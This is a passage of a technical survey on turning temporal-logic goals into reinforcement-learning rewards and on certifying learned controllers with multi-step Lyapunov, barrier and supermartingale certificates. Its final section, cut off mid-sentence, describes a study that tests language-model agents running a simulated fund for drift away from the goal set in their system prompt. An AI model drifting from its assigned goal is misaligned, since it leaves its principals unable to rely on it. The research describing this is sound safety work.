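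If a run violates "always safe", it does so at a particular step, and anyone who watches long enough will see the violation. Requirements of this kind are called *safety* properties. A *liveness* property, such as "somebody will eventually press the button", can still come true after any finite beginning, so no finite observation can refute it. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider formalized the distinction in 1985 and proved that every requirement on runs is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. In "stay out of the water until you dock, and do dock", the first part is a safety property and the second is a liveness property.

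Watching a robot for a finite time can't confirm or refute that it will "eventually always" be docked. It may leave after a year in the dock, or it may dock for the first time tomorrow and stay. An observer can settle the question only if they also know something about the environment, for instance that the robot has fallen into a pit with no exit.

### No discount factor suits every world

The simplest way to express "eventually goal" as a reward is to give 1 on arrival. The value of a policy is then the expected value of γᵀ, where T is the arrival time. Suppose one route takes a single step but has a 40% chance of ending in a trap, while another takes 20 steps and always succeeds. The agent prefers the certain route if γ²⁰ > 0.6γ, which means γ must be above about 0.973.

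At γ = 0.99, the agent still refuses a route that is certain to reach the target if the route is longer than 51 steps. For the agent to accept such a route, γ has to be above about 0.9995 if the route takes 1,000 steps, and above about 0.999995 if it takes 100,000. Whatever γ the designer picks, the agent will refuse a certain route if it is long enough.

A designer may have a map of the world and still not know how long a route takes. Suppose the certain route is a single door that opens with probability p at each attempt. That route is worth pγ/(1 − γ + γp), so at γ = 0.99 the agent chooses it over the 60% route only if p is above about 1.5%. A designer who doesn't know p cannot tell whether 0.99 is high enough.

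A *reward machine* has finitely many internal states, which it updates as the agent moves, and it bases each reward on its current state and the agent's latest move. It can record, for example, whether the agent has already visited the target. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no reward machine with discounting works for "eventually goal" if the designer has to choose it without knowing the transition probabilities. Their proof covers even rewards that depend on the agent's whole history. It uses a setting in which the agent chooses once between a short path to the goal and a waiting room with a door to the goal.

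1. Suppose that the short path always works and the door never opens. A correct reward must then give the short path a higher discounted total, by some margin.
2. Now suppose instead that the door opens with a tiny probability at each step. An agent in the waiting room will eventually reach the goal with probability one.
3. If the short path also fails occasionally, the waiting room becomes the better choice.
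4. But nearly all the discounted weight falls on the first steps, when the door is almost certainly still closed. The totals have hardly changed, so the agent still takes the short path.

Discounting can make an agent choose a much less reliable path to the target. With a reward of 1 on arrival, γ = 0.99 and a door that opens once in 10,000 steps on average, the agent takes a short path that fails 99% of the time rather than wait for the door.

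A designer who knows the probabilities does not need to discount. *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) treats the probability of reaching a target before a forbidden set as an undiscounted total reward. It proves that, under mild conditions, some policy that always chooses the same action in the same state is optimal. One condition is that every policy eventually reaches one of the two sets. Without it, an agent might be able to wait forever instead of taking the 60% route. The agent's value V then satisfies V = max(V, 0.6), which is true of every number from 0.6 upwards. The true value is 0.6, and at that value waiting looks as good as taking the route.

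### Average reward and the two docks

Average reward works for the simplest formulas. For "eventually goal", Alur and colleagues use a reward machine that gives 0 until the agent reaches the goal and 1 at every step after that. The average is 1 for every run that reaches the goal, however late, and 0 for every other run, so the expected average equals the probability of reaching the goal. For "always safe", the machine gives 1 at each step until the first violation.

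The obvious reward for "eventually always", 1 for each step at the target, fails, however. Suppose a robot can choose between two docks. It would stay at the sheltered dock for good, but 1% of attempts to get there end in a trap. It is certain to reach the exposed dock, but a gust pushes it off once in 1,000 steps on average, and it returns on the next step. The average reward per step is 0.99 for the sheltered dock and about 0.999 for the exposed one, so the robot chooses the exposed dock. Yet it would have a 99% chance of eventually staying docked forever if it chose the sheltered dock, and it has no chance at the exposed one.

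(Many designers would prefer the exposed dock too. In that case the formula is wrong for them, and they should use the average.)

"Always eventually" has a similar problem. Hahn and colleagues compare two policies. The first is certain to do what the formula requires once every ten steps. The second does it at every step in half of all runs and never in the other half. If each occasion earns a reward of 1, the second policy has the higher expected average reward, 0.5 per step against 0.1. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine for average reward can capture "always eventually" in every world if the machine's only input is whether the required event happens at each step.

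### From a formula to an automaton

Most translations begin by turning the formula into a *Büchi automaton*, a finite-state machine that reads the run step by step. Some of its transitions are marked as *accepting*, and the formula is true of a run if the automaton can take accepting transitions infinitely often.

For "eventually always docked", the automaton can have three states: "waiting", "committed" and "failed". It starts in "waiting", where no transition is accepting, and may switch to "committed" at any time. From then on, every step with the robot docked is accepting, and a single step away from the dock sends the automaton to "failed" forever. The switch is a prediction that the robot will never leave the dock again. No fixed rule based on the past can make this prediction correctly for every run, so the translation makes the switch an extra action that the agent can choose. The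 automaton is called *limit-deterministic* because it has no choices left after the switch.

An earlier translation, published in 2014, used *Rabin automata*, which also list events that must eventually stop. Hahn and colleagues found cases where this translation gives the wrong policy. In one, a robot on a 2 × 2 grid must settle in either of two good cells and avoid a bad one. Each move takes it to its horizontal or vertical neighbour at random. Its first move always leads to a good cell, so it can succeed in every run by staying there. But the older translation can reward only one good cell at a time. If both directions are equally likely, the robot leaves the other good cell whenever it lands there, and a third of all runs end in the bad cell.

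Limit-deterministic automata are still used. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) adopts them because both Rabin automata and ordinary Büchi automata cause problems in reinforcement learning.

### Rewarding the accepting steps

Hahn and colleagues turn the automaton into a reward by ending the run with a small probability 1−ζ after each accepting transition. The agent receives a reward of 1 when the run ends this way, and no other reward. It receives this reward with probability 1 on a run with infinitely many accepting transitions, and with probability 1 − ζᵏ on a run with only k of them.

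This works like discounting that applies only to accepting transitions. Time spent on the way to the target isn't discounted, so a route that is certain to succeed, however long, beats the 60% route. The remaining error comes from runs that take some accepting transitions and then no more. If the robot commits, stays docked for 20 steps and leaves for good, it wins 88% of the time at ζ = 0.9, but only 2% of the time at ζ = 0.999.

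Hahn and colleagues prove that the agent's policy is optimal for the formula once (1−ζ)f is less than d. Here d is the difference in success probability between the best policy and the next best, and f is the largest average number of accepting transitions any policy takes before its run settles into a recurrent class. If the best two policies succeed in 90% and 89% of runs and f is 50, any ζ above 0.9998 is enough. But both d and f depend on the transition probabilities, which the agent has to learn.

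If some policy makes the formula true with probability one, every ζ works in theory, but a low ζ can still mislead a learner in practice. Hahn and colleagues tested a world with two routes, one of which had many accepting transitions but a bad ending. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience, assigned both routes the same value until ζ was high enough.

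The lottery also leaves the agent without any discounting between accepting steps, which can stop Q-learning from converging to the right values. In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out that if all of Q-learning's estimates start at 1, it may never lower any of them. The equation V = max(V, 0.6) has the same problem, since V = 1 also solves it.

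The method therefore uses two discount factors. In an accepting state, the agent receives a reward of 1−γ_B and discounts by γ_B. In every other state, it receives no reward and discounts by γ, which is much closer to 1. Staying in accepting states forever is worth (1−γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1. As both factors approach 1, with γ approaching much faster, the value of every policy approaches its probability of making the formula true.

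In their experiments, Bozkurt and colleagues used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999. With these values, an agent would choose a route certain to succeed over the 60% route if the certain route took no more than about 51,000 steps, instead of 51. In one experiment, a simulated robot on a grid had to settle in a safe cell without entering a forbidden one. The shortest route from one corner carried a 20% risk of entering a forbidden cell, and after 100,000 practice runs the robot had learned a longer route that avoided this risk.

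The two factors can still be too low for some worlds. Under these settings, a patrol robot that is certain to visit its charger once every 1,000 steps gets a value of only about 0.50, even though it makes "always eventually" true in every run. As with the Blackwell discount factor, high enough values exist for every finite world, but the designer needs the transition probabilities to calculate them. Alur and colleagues note that programmers using the lottery choose a large default value for ζ. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) calls all such schemes "LTL-in-the-limit" objectives and treats them as stand-ins for the formula.

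### Small errors with large effects

Even with the right parameters, a learner works with estimates, and a tiny error in an estimate can reverse the best policy for a formula. Suppose a robot on a ledge must never fall. It can stand still or jump to another ledge, where it would be safe forever. If the robot never slips while standing still and the jump always fails, it should stand still. Now suppose it has a one in a million chance of slipping at each step, and the jump has the same chance of succeeding. Standing still forever then leads to a fall with probability one, so the best policy is to jump, although the jump nearly always fails.

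Alur and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that LTL objectives are not *robust*. A discounted sum is robust, because a very small change in the probabilities changes it only slightly. They conclude that no translation to discounted reward can guarantee that every nearly optimal policy for the reward is also nearly optimal for the formula. The result holds even if the translation adds states and random events of its own, as the lottery does, but it assumes that each step of the translated problem takes at most a fixed number of steps in the real world.

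Yang and colleagues study what an agent can learn from a limited number of samples, using a standard called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. For any tolerance ε and any risk δ, the algorithm must find, with probability at least 1−δ, a policy whose success probability is within ε of the best. The number of samples it needs may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. They prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is *finitary*, meaning that after some fixed number of steps, one can always tell whether it is true.

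The proof that "eventually goal" is not learnable uses two worlds. In each, the agent starts in a room with two levers. At each pull, one lever sends it to the goal with probability p and the other sends it to a trap with probability p. Otherwise it stays in the room. The two worlds differ only in which lever is which. Until the agent has seen somebody leave the room, it can do no better than guess. To keep the risk of a wrong policy below δ, it needs at least

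N = log(2δ) / log(1−p)

samples. For δ = 0.1, this is about 160 samples at p = 0.01 and 1.6 million at p = 10⁻⁶. No number of samples is enough for every p. Unlike the agent at the two doors, this one can start again after entering the trap. Its difficulty is that the informative event may be arbitrarily rare.

Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on this problem with values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001. The rarer the event, the more samples the algorithms needed to find a good policy reliably.

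A discounting agent can meet the PAC standard because it is allowed to ignore such events. At γ = 0.99 and p = 10⁻⁶, pulling the good lever forever has a discounted value of about 0.0001. Both levers are therefore within any reasonable tolerance of the optimal value, and the agent can meet the standard without knowing which one leads to the goal.

Yang and colleagues list several ways around their result. A guarantee becomes possible again if, for example, the designer can promise that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001. Some algorithms report the best tolerance they achieved, though it may be too loose to be useful. The designer can also set a deadline. "Docked at every step from 1,000 to 2,000" is finitary and therefore learnable, but it allows the robot to leave at step 2,001.

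### A reward machine that records what it has seen

Alur and colleagues left open whether every LTL formula has an exact translation to average reward. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) proves that every formula does. The translation uses a reward machine with only finite memory, and any policy that maximizes its average reward also maximizes the probability that the formula is true, whatever the transition probabilities.

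Some memory is necessary even if the designer knows all the probabilities. Suppose a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that never leaves home and a car that visits once and then stays at home forever make the same moves in the long run, so a reward that depends only on the current move gives them the same average. A machine that counts visits can give 1 per step after the first visit and 0 after a second.

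To handle unknown worlds, Le and colleagues' machine also records every observed transition. It searches this record for regions where the agent can stay forever while making the formula true, and gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent spends in such a region while following a fixed choice of actions. Without the requirement to follow those actions, a robot that has to keep visiting its charger could collect the reward by standing next to the charger and never visiting it.

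At the exposed dock, the machine at first gives a reward of 1 per step, because nothing in its record shows that the robot can be pushed off. After the first gust, the record shows that trying to stay there keeps leading away from the dock, so the reward stops and the average is 0. At the sheltered dock the reward continues forever, so choosing that dock averages 0.99. Both averages now equal the probability that the formula is true. The rewards the machine gave by mistake don't affect the average because they came in finitely many steps, whereas discounting would have given those early steps the most weight.

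This does not contradict the theorem about "always eventually". That theorem concerns a single machine for all worlds, whose only input is whether the event happens, while Le and colleagues build a machine for a particular list of states and give it the agent's current state as input. Their machine can be very large, because 20 possible transitions give about a million possible records, and each further transition doubles the number. If the designer knows in advance which transitions are possible, even without knowing how likely they are, a machine about as large as the automaton is enough.

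### Learning in the limit

The agent still has to maximize the average reward in a world it does not know. Le and colleagues have it solve a series of discounted problems. In round k, a standard algorithm solves the problem for γ = 1 − 1/k, with a tolerance of 1/k and a 1/k² risk of failure. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is about 1.64, so the expected number of failed rounds is at most 1.64, and with probability one only finitely many rounds fail.

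In the other rounds, the policy is eventually exactly right. If a policy's average reward is lower than the best by d, its discounted total in round k is lower by roughly d times k. This loss grows while the tolerance shrinks, so the algorithm rejects the policy from some round on. For the certain route of 1,000 steps, the discount factor becomes high enough after about 2,000 rounds. The designer does not need to know the Blackwell discount factor, because the series of discount factors eventually passes it.

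Yang and colleagues' theorem still holds, because Le and colleagues show only that in every finite world there is some round after which the algorithm's policies are always optimal. PAC learning would require a number of samples, fixed in advance, that works for every world. In the room with two levers, an agent that keeps trying will eventually see an exit, whatever p is, but nobody can say beforehand how long it will take. The algorithm also never signals that it has finished, so a designer who stops it after a million rounds has to check whether the policy is optimal in some other way, such as with a certificate.

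The guarantee also assumes that the agent can practice in a simulator. If it learns in a world where mistakes are irreversible, it may find the right policy too late to use it. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) studies average-reward learning for continuing tasks, where nothing resets the world between attempts.

### Discounting the goal itself

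An agent that maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula "eventually goal" has no reason to hurry, since arriving in a million years counts as much as arriving tomorrow. A designer can add a discounted reward to choose between equally reliable policies. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (2023) combines the two objectives and shows that satisfying the formula takes strict priority if its weight is large enough. The weight needed depends on the environment. For example, it must be above 100,000 if the discounted rewards of two policies can differ by 100 and their success probabilities by as little as 0.1 percentage points.

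A more radical option is to build discounting into the logic. In a common version, "eventually goal" has the value γᵀ instead of 1 if the agent first arrives at time T, and "always safe" has the value 1 − γᵀ if the first violation comes at time T. A formula is then no longer simply true or false. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) shows that this removes the sensitivity to small changes in the probabilities, and uses a reward machine to translate discounted formulas into discounted rewards.

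For the robot on the ledge, the discounted formula gives the more sensible answer. At γ = 0.99, a one in a million chance of slipping lowers the value of standing still by only about 0.0001, so the robot stays where it is. But a certain fall at step 500 lowers the value by less than 0.007, and reaching the goal at that step adds less than 0.007. The agent also takes the 60% route again if the certain one has more than 51 steps. Its reward now matches its formula exactly, but it can maximize that formula without reaching a distant target.

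## Proving that a pendulum controller arrives when it must first swing away

A designer who trains a controller on a formula or a discounted reward still has to check that the controller reaches its target. A Lyapunov function can prove this for a whole region of starting states at once, but its value has to fall at every step, and some controllers reach the target only by first moving away from it. A common test case is a pendulum with a weak motor.

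Suppose a weight of 1 kg hangs from a light rod 1 m long, with a motor at the pivot. The target is the weight at rest directly above the pivot. Gravity exerts a torque of up to 10 N·m on the rod, but the motor can produce only 2 N·m, so the motor can hold the pendulum no more than 11.5° from the lowest point.

To swing the pendulum higher, the motor has to push in the direction of movement, reversing whenever the pendulum does. Without friction, the first four swings reach 23°, 48°, 76° and 115° from the lowest point, on alternating sides. The pendulum falls back through the lowest point after each of these, and the fifth swing has enough energy to reach the top.

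### Measures that rise along the way

The distance from the target grows during each of those falls, so it is not a Lyapunov function. The energy the pendulum still lacks is a better candidate, because it shrinks whenever the motor pushes in the direction of movement. But it is also zero when the pendulum passes the lowest point at 6.3 m/s, and a Lyapunov function may be zero only at the target.

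The number of steps left until arrival falls by one at each step. But we can calculate it for a state only if we already know the controller arrives from there. It also jumps between neighbouring states when one needs four swings and the other five, which makes it hard for a neural network to represent.

A learning algorithm often produces a value function V along with the controller, but as in the earlier linear examples, discounting can make V rise from one step to the next. Since V(x) = L + γV(x′), where L is the cost of the current step and x′ is the next state, V rises whenever L is less than (1−γ)V(x), which happens when L is low compared with the costs of later steps. If the cost measures distance from upright, this can happen at the high point of a swing, because the pendulum is about to fall through the lowest point, where the cost is highest.

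### Comparing the present with the next M steps

Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, use a condition that allows such rises. V must still be zero at the target and positive elsewhere. But instead of falling at every step, it has to satisfy

(1/M) [σ₁V(x₁) + σ₂V(x₂) + … + σ_M V(x_M)] < V(x)

in every state x other than the target. Here x₁ to x_M are the next M states under the controller. The weights σ₁ to σ_M may depend on x, but they cannot be negative and must average at least 1.

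The idea of letting the function rise for a few steps is older. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2008), in *Non-monotonic Lyapunov functions for stability of discrete time nonlinear and switched systems*, proposed conditions under which it only has to fall on average every few steps. In the simplest one, some number α of at least 0 must satisfy

α[V(x₂) − V(x)] + [V(x₁) − V(x)] < 0.

This is the condition above for M = 2, with weights 2/(1+α) and 2α/(1+α).

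We can see in four steps why the general condition implies convergence.

1. At least one of the next M values of V must be lower than V(x). If none were, their weighted average could not be lower either.
2. We move to a state with a lower value and apply the condition again. This gives a series of states, at most M steps apart, along which V keeps falling.
3. The largest fall available within M steps varies continuously with the state and is positive everywhere except at the target. In a bounded region that stays clear of the target, it therefore cannot get arbitrarily small, so V goes to zero along the series.
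4. The states between two members of the series cannot be far away. If one step multiplies the distance from the target by at most a constant, M − 1 steps can multiply it only by a fixed power of that constant. The whole run therefore converges.

### A system with two numbers

Suppose each step takes a controlled system from state (a, b) to (2b, 0.2a). From (0, 1) it goes to (2, 0) and then to (0, 0.4). Its squared distance from the target (0, 0) rises from 1 to 4, then falls to 0.16. Two steps take any state (a, b) to (0.4a, 0.4b), which multiplies the squared distance by 0.16. The two-step condition therefore holds everywhere if all the weight is on the second step.

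If each step costs the squared distance, we can also follow the value function:

| Step | State | Squared distance | Value function, γ = 0.5 | Value function, γ = 1 | Squared distance now plus next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | 3.13 | 5.95 | 5 |
| 1 | (2, 0) | 4 | 4.25 | 4.95 | 4.16 |
| 2 | (0, 0.4) | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 3 | (0.8, 0) | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 4 | (0, 0.16) | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

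The discounted value function rises at the first step for any discount factor γ below about 0.78, even though the system converges and its motion does not depend on γ.

The last column shows an ordinary Lyapunov function, which falls at every step. Ahmadi and Parrilo show that such a function always exists when their conditions hold, so the multi-step condition can prove convergence only where an ordinary Lyapunov function also could. But it lets the designer use a simple function, such as the squared distance, and have the computer calculate its values several steps ahead.

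Long and colleagues also give a formula for an ordinary Lyapunov function, but it fails in this example. They multiply the next M − 1 values of V by β, β² and so on, with β below a certain limit, and add them to the present value. With weights of 0.4 and 1.6, the two-step condition holds for the squared distance, and the limit on β is 0.2. At β = 0.1, their sum rises from 1.4 at (0, 1) to 4.016 at (2, 0). Their proof leaves out a positive term. If we instead multiply the next value by 0.8, which is half the second weight, the sum falls from 4.2 to 4.128. The convergence theorem has a separate proof, so this mistake does not affect it.

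### A wider range of discount factors

Long and colleagues first applied their condition to the example in which the error doubles at every step. The optimal controller there converges for γ above 1/3, but an existing one-step test proved convergence only for γ above 0.8090. With two steps and weights of 1.54 and 0.46, their condition proved it for γ above 0.6229. Longer horizons brought the threshold closer to 1/3.

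They present this as a limitation of the classical method. But with a single variable, the squared error falls at every step whenever the controller converges, so an ordinary Lyapunov function exists for every γ above 1/3. The one-step test fails to find this function because it replaces the discounted value function with the larger undiscounted one, and because its inequalities must hold for every possible push instead of only those the controller makes. Looking further ahead partly offsets this. The two-variable system better illustrates a function that has to rise.

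### Testing trained controllers on random states

For trained neural controllers, Long and colleagues build V from the learned value function and a second network, both shifted to be zero at the target. They add a small multiple of the squared distance from the target so that V is positive everywhere else. For each state, a third network sets the weights for averaging V over the next M steps. Training penalizes the second and third networks wherever this average is less than 2% below the present value of V. If the average is at least 2% lower at every state, V falls by at least 2% within every M steps. For M = 15, V needs at most 228 such falls, or 3,420 steps, to reach 1% of its starting value.

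They tested this on a pendulum whose motor could produce at most a fifth of gravity's maximum torque. With M = 15, all 10,000 randomly chosen states satisfied the condition, for controllers from three learning algorithms. On cart-pole, where a cart has to move back and forth to swing a pole upright, all 1,000,000 sampled states satisfied the condition with M = 20. That test covered only two of the algorithms, because the third had produced a controller that failed from some starting states. Training the certificate on one workstation took about 40 minutes for the pendulum and four hours for the cart-pole.

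This test requires only a simulator that can start in any state, not the equations of motion. But it does not prove convergence. If 10,000 random states all pass, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of states fail. For the pendulum, failing states could still fill a patch about 0.17 radians wide and 0.17 radians per second high, where the controller might get stuck.

Some state has to fail the condition if the motor's push varies continuously with the pendulum's position and speed. When the pendulum is at rest level with the pivot on the right, gravity turns it downwards and the motor is too weak to prevent this. On the left, gravity turns it in the opposite direction. As the starting position moves from one side to the other through the lowest point, the total torque changes direction continuously, so it must be zero somewhere in between. A pendulum at rest there stays there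 forever, so V never changes and the condition fails at that state and very close to it. A small disturbance would probably free the pendulum, but a correct proof could not cover every state, and testing 10,000 samples did not reveal this.

Long and colleagues also leave out a small ball around the target because trained controllers often settle near the target instead of on it. The ball has a radius of 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart-pole. Even a perfect result outside the ball would therefore show only that the system gets close to the target.

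*Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems* (Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky, 2018) shows that a continuous-time system still reaches a neighbourhood of its target and stays there if a function V falls everywhere except in some patches, provided the patches are small enough and V cannot rise too quickly inside them. The state crosses each patch before V can rise much. This argument requires the system to have no resting states in the region outside that neighbourhood, and the pendulum violates this requirement.

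The theorem also weakens as the number of variables n grows, because one of its error terms is proportional to ε^(1/n), where ε is the largest volume a patch may have. If ε is one millionth, ε^(1/n) is 0.001 for two variables and 0.1 for six.

### Checking every state

To prove that the condition holds throughout a region, a computer has to check infinitely many states. Long and colleagues used a verifier called α,β-CROWN, which calculates limits on a neural network's output over a box of inputs. If the weighted average is low enough even at the upper limit, every state in the box passes. If the limits are too loose to decide, the verifier splits the box and checks each part.

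For this part, they fixed the weights in advance and trained new controllers together with their certificates. The certified region contains all states where V is at most some level ρ. A run may leave the region, but it must return within M steps and stay within the larger area the verifier has checked.

| System | Certified volume, M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 |
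| Car following a circular path | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 |
| Flying robot with two rotors | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 |

The pendulum's region more than doubled, while the other two grew by about 10%. Even the largest pendulum region covers only about 16% of the area examined. Since the controller was different each time, the table does not show how much of the growth came from the certificate alone.

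This pendulum also had a much stronger motor. The pendulum weighed 0.15 kg and was 0.5 m long, so gravity's torque was at most 0.74 N·m. The motor could produce 6 N·m, enough to lift the pendulum directly. Long and colleagues' proof therefore covers a pendulum that doesn't need to swing away first, and their evidence for one that does is a successful sampled test.

Verification takes longer as M grows, because the verifier has to calculate limits for every intermediate state. Long and colleagues do not know how to find the smallest M that works for a given system. They have not applied the method to systems with many variables, such as humanoid robots. They say that verifying learned weights together with the controller and certificate is still too demanding for existing tools.

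Part of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. *Hyperlyve* (2026) studies exact checks for a common type of network that divides the state space into many regions and is linear in each. It proves that checking whether the function such a network computes always falls is co-NP-complete, even for one step at a time. If someone finds a state where the function rises, anyone can confirm it quickly, but no known method can quickly rule out such states in every case.

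Other recent work makes candidates easier to find. *MSACL* (2025) rewards the controller during training when the certificate's value falls over several steps. Early in training, the value often doesn't fall as required, which makes the learned certificate unreliable. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes the function and a logic solver or the proof assistant Lean checks it, so a bad proposal wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof.

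Multi-step conditions can also prove safety. A *barrier certificate* is a function that stays below a fixed level on every run from a starting state and is at or above that level at every unsafe state. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses a version whose conditions cover K steps together. The function must be below the level at the first K states, and whenever it is below the level at K states in a row, it must be below it at the next state too. By induction, it is below the level at every later state, so the run never reaches an unsafe one. This can prove that a robot stays out of the water, but it doesn't prove that the robot ever docks.

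### When the equations are slightly wrong

All these proofs apply only to the equations given to the verifier. Long and colleagues verified a pendulum model with an exact mass, exact friction and time steps of 0.05 seconds. If the real pendulum is heavier, the proof does not apply to it unless V falls by enough to allow for the difference.

*Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions* gives this margin explicitly for a certificate estimated from data. The estimated fall must be large enough to cover two errors, one in the estimate of the fall itself and one from the controller acting on an imperfect estimate of the state. As with numerical errors in a controller, the guarantee holds only down to some distance from the target. In the system with two numbers, the squared distance falls by 84% over two steps. If the errors could add up to 0.01, the certificate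 would prove a fall only where the squared distance is above 0.012, which means a distance of at least 0.11 from the target.

A larger M makes the function easier to find but requires predicting further ahead. If a model underestimates the distance by 1% at each step, its prediction after 15 steps is about 14% too low, which is more than a 2% margin would cover.

### A satellite that spins faster before it stops

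A newly released satellite usually tumbles. Small satellites often stop themselves with magnetic coils that push against the Earth's magnetic field, but the coils cannot produce a turning force around the direction of the field. Standard controllers only ever reduce the spin, so if the remaining spin is around that direction, they can get stuck until the field changes as the satellite moves along its orbit.

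In *Building a Better B-Dot*, Willis, Fisch and colleagues (2024) use Ahmadi and Parrilo's two-step condition to plan ahead. Suppose a satellite has 1 unit of angular momentum, all of it along the magnetic field, and the field will turn by 30° before the next push. A controller that never increases the momentum can do nothing at first, and its second push reduces the squared momentum only to 0.75. With strong enough coils, a better controller uses its first push to put the momentum at right angles to the new field, which doubles the momentum and raises its square from 1 to 4. Its second push then removes all the momentum.

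Willis and colleagues compared their controller with five others in simulations from 100 random starting states. Only theirs reduced the momentum to 1% of its starting value within two hours in every run, and it took an hour or less in most of them. The tests simulated realistic sensor noise but did not use a real satellite.

The designer has to know the satellite's angular momentum, the current magnetic field and the field at the next step. The proof shows that the squared momentum falls on average over two steps if the coils have unlimited strength and the field prediction is exact. In practice, the controller limits its pushes and estimates the next field from the satellite's sensors.

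A bad estimate can leave the momentum higher than it was at the start. In our example, if the field turned by only 25°, the best second push would still bring the squared momentum down to 0.03, but if it turned by 30° the other way, the squared momentum would be at least three times its starting value of 1. The method also depends on the field changing direction, so Willis and colleagues left out orbits close to the equator.

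Another use is control over unreliable networks. In *Stability Analysis for Nonlinear Weakly Hard Real-Time Control Systems*, Hertneck, Linsenmayer and Allgöwer (2020) let V rise while signals to the controller or the motor are missing, as long as it falls from one selected moment when a signal arrives to the next. The designer must know a firm limit on the losses, for example that at least two of any five signals in a row get through. Knowing only that 10% are lost on average is not enough, because 900 successes could be followed by 100 failures. Given a suitable limit and a correct model of the machine, they can prove convergence, but the proof no longer applies if losses exceed the limit.

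### Certificates for random systems

When chance affects the system, V may rise at any step, so the designer requires it to fall on average. A quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value is called a *supermartingale*. Suppose V is never negative, and outside the target its expected next value is always lower by at least some fixed amount d. The system then reaches the target with probability one, in at most V/d steps on average, where V is the starting value, because V's average cannot keep falling by d per step without going below zero.

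For example, a robot is 10 m from its dock. At each step it moves 1 m closer with probability 0.6 and 1 m further away with probability 0.4. Although the distance sometimes rises, it falls by an average of 0.2 m per step, so the robot arrives with probability one, in 50 steps on average.

A second supermartingale can bound the risk of an accident on the way. When the robot is n metres from the dock, the expected next value of 1.5ⁿ equals its present value. Because the average of 1.5ⁿ cannot rise, the probability that it ever reaches 1.5¹⁰ times its starting value is at most 1/1.5¹⁰. If the robot starts 10 m from the dock and there is a pit 20 m from the dock, the probability that it falls in is at most about 1.7%.

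These proofs depend on the designer knowing the probabilities. If the robot moves closer with a probability of only 0.55, the true risk of falling into the pit is about 12%. If the probability is 0.45 and there is no pit, the robot has only a 13% chance of ever arriving.

Osinenko and Yaremenko (2025), in *Some remarks on stochastic converse Lyapunov theorems*, approach the problem from the other direction and without supermartingales. They start with a policy that converges with probability at least 1−η and a bound on how quickly it converges, then construct a Lyapunov function that decays with at least the same probability. The designer needs the convergence bound to construct this function.

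### Checking the certificate while the system runs

Sometimes the designer has no equations at all and can only run the system and watch it. As with any liveness property, no finite run can show that the system fails to converge. But a certificate makes a claim about every single step, and an observer can catch a violation of that. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, build on this idea. Their monitor watches the controller and its certificate together and records each state in which one of the certificate's conditions fails. A learning algorithm then retrains both on these states. (For a multi-step certificate, a monitor would have to wait up to M steps before it could report a failure.)

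The method was tested on a simulated delivery drone that had to avoid 1,024 other drones. Its controller, which had a barrier certificate, was safe 93.99% of the time.

| Method | States used for retraining | Time spent safe | Time the barrier satisfied its step condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | – | 93.99% | 45.38% |
| Monitoring only for unsafe states | 878 | 96.61% | – |
| Monitoring the certificate as well | 548 | 99.13% | 90.66% |

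Monitoring the certificate gave a better result with fewer examples, probably because it also flags states that are still safe but lead to unsafe ones. A second version estimates how soon a violation could happen, so it can warn in advance.

This method does not use a model, so a model's errors cannot affect it, but it does not prove anything. The repaired certificate still violated its step condition about 9% of the time. Yu and colleagues say that a repaired controller could be worse than the original, though they never saw this happen. They recommend the method for controllers that are already safe at least 90% of the time. When their monitor finds no more violations, the designer knows only that the certificate held in the states the system visited.

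## Language-model agents holding a goal through a long task

Nobody knows how to construct a useful certificate for an agent built on a large language model. The agent runs in a loop in which the model reads its instructions and recent history, picks a tool, such as one that sends an email or buys shares, and reads the result. Its state therefore includes a text that may be tens of thousands of words long, with no obvious measure of how far the agent is from its target. The designer usually states the target in words, in a *system prompt* at the beginning of the text, and the agent receives no reward while it works. Without a certificate, researchers have to give agents long tasks and watch what they do.

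### A fund manager with a temporary goal

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested agents for *goal drift*, a tendency to depart from the original goal over time. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund, and each step represented one quarter of trading. The system prompt told the agent either to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio or to maximize profits. A different group of stocks suited each goal, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was following.

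In one experiment, the agent traded for 30 quarters while news articles and emails pushed it towards the other goal. A stakeholder might complain about low profits, for example, but none of the messages contained an instruction to change goals. In another experiment, an agent with the emissions goal had instructions to pursue profits first, as a step towards lower emissions. Like the pendulum, it had to move away from its target before it could reach it. When the fund reached a milestone, such as $5 billion under management, the agent had to notice this and switch back to the emissions goal. It then had ten quarters to adjust its portfolio to match.

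Arike and colleagues compared each run with a baseline run, in which the agent had the same goal but no pressure and no earlier holdings. They used two scores:

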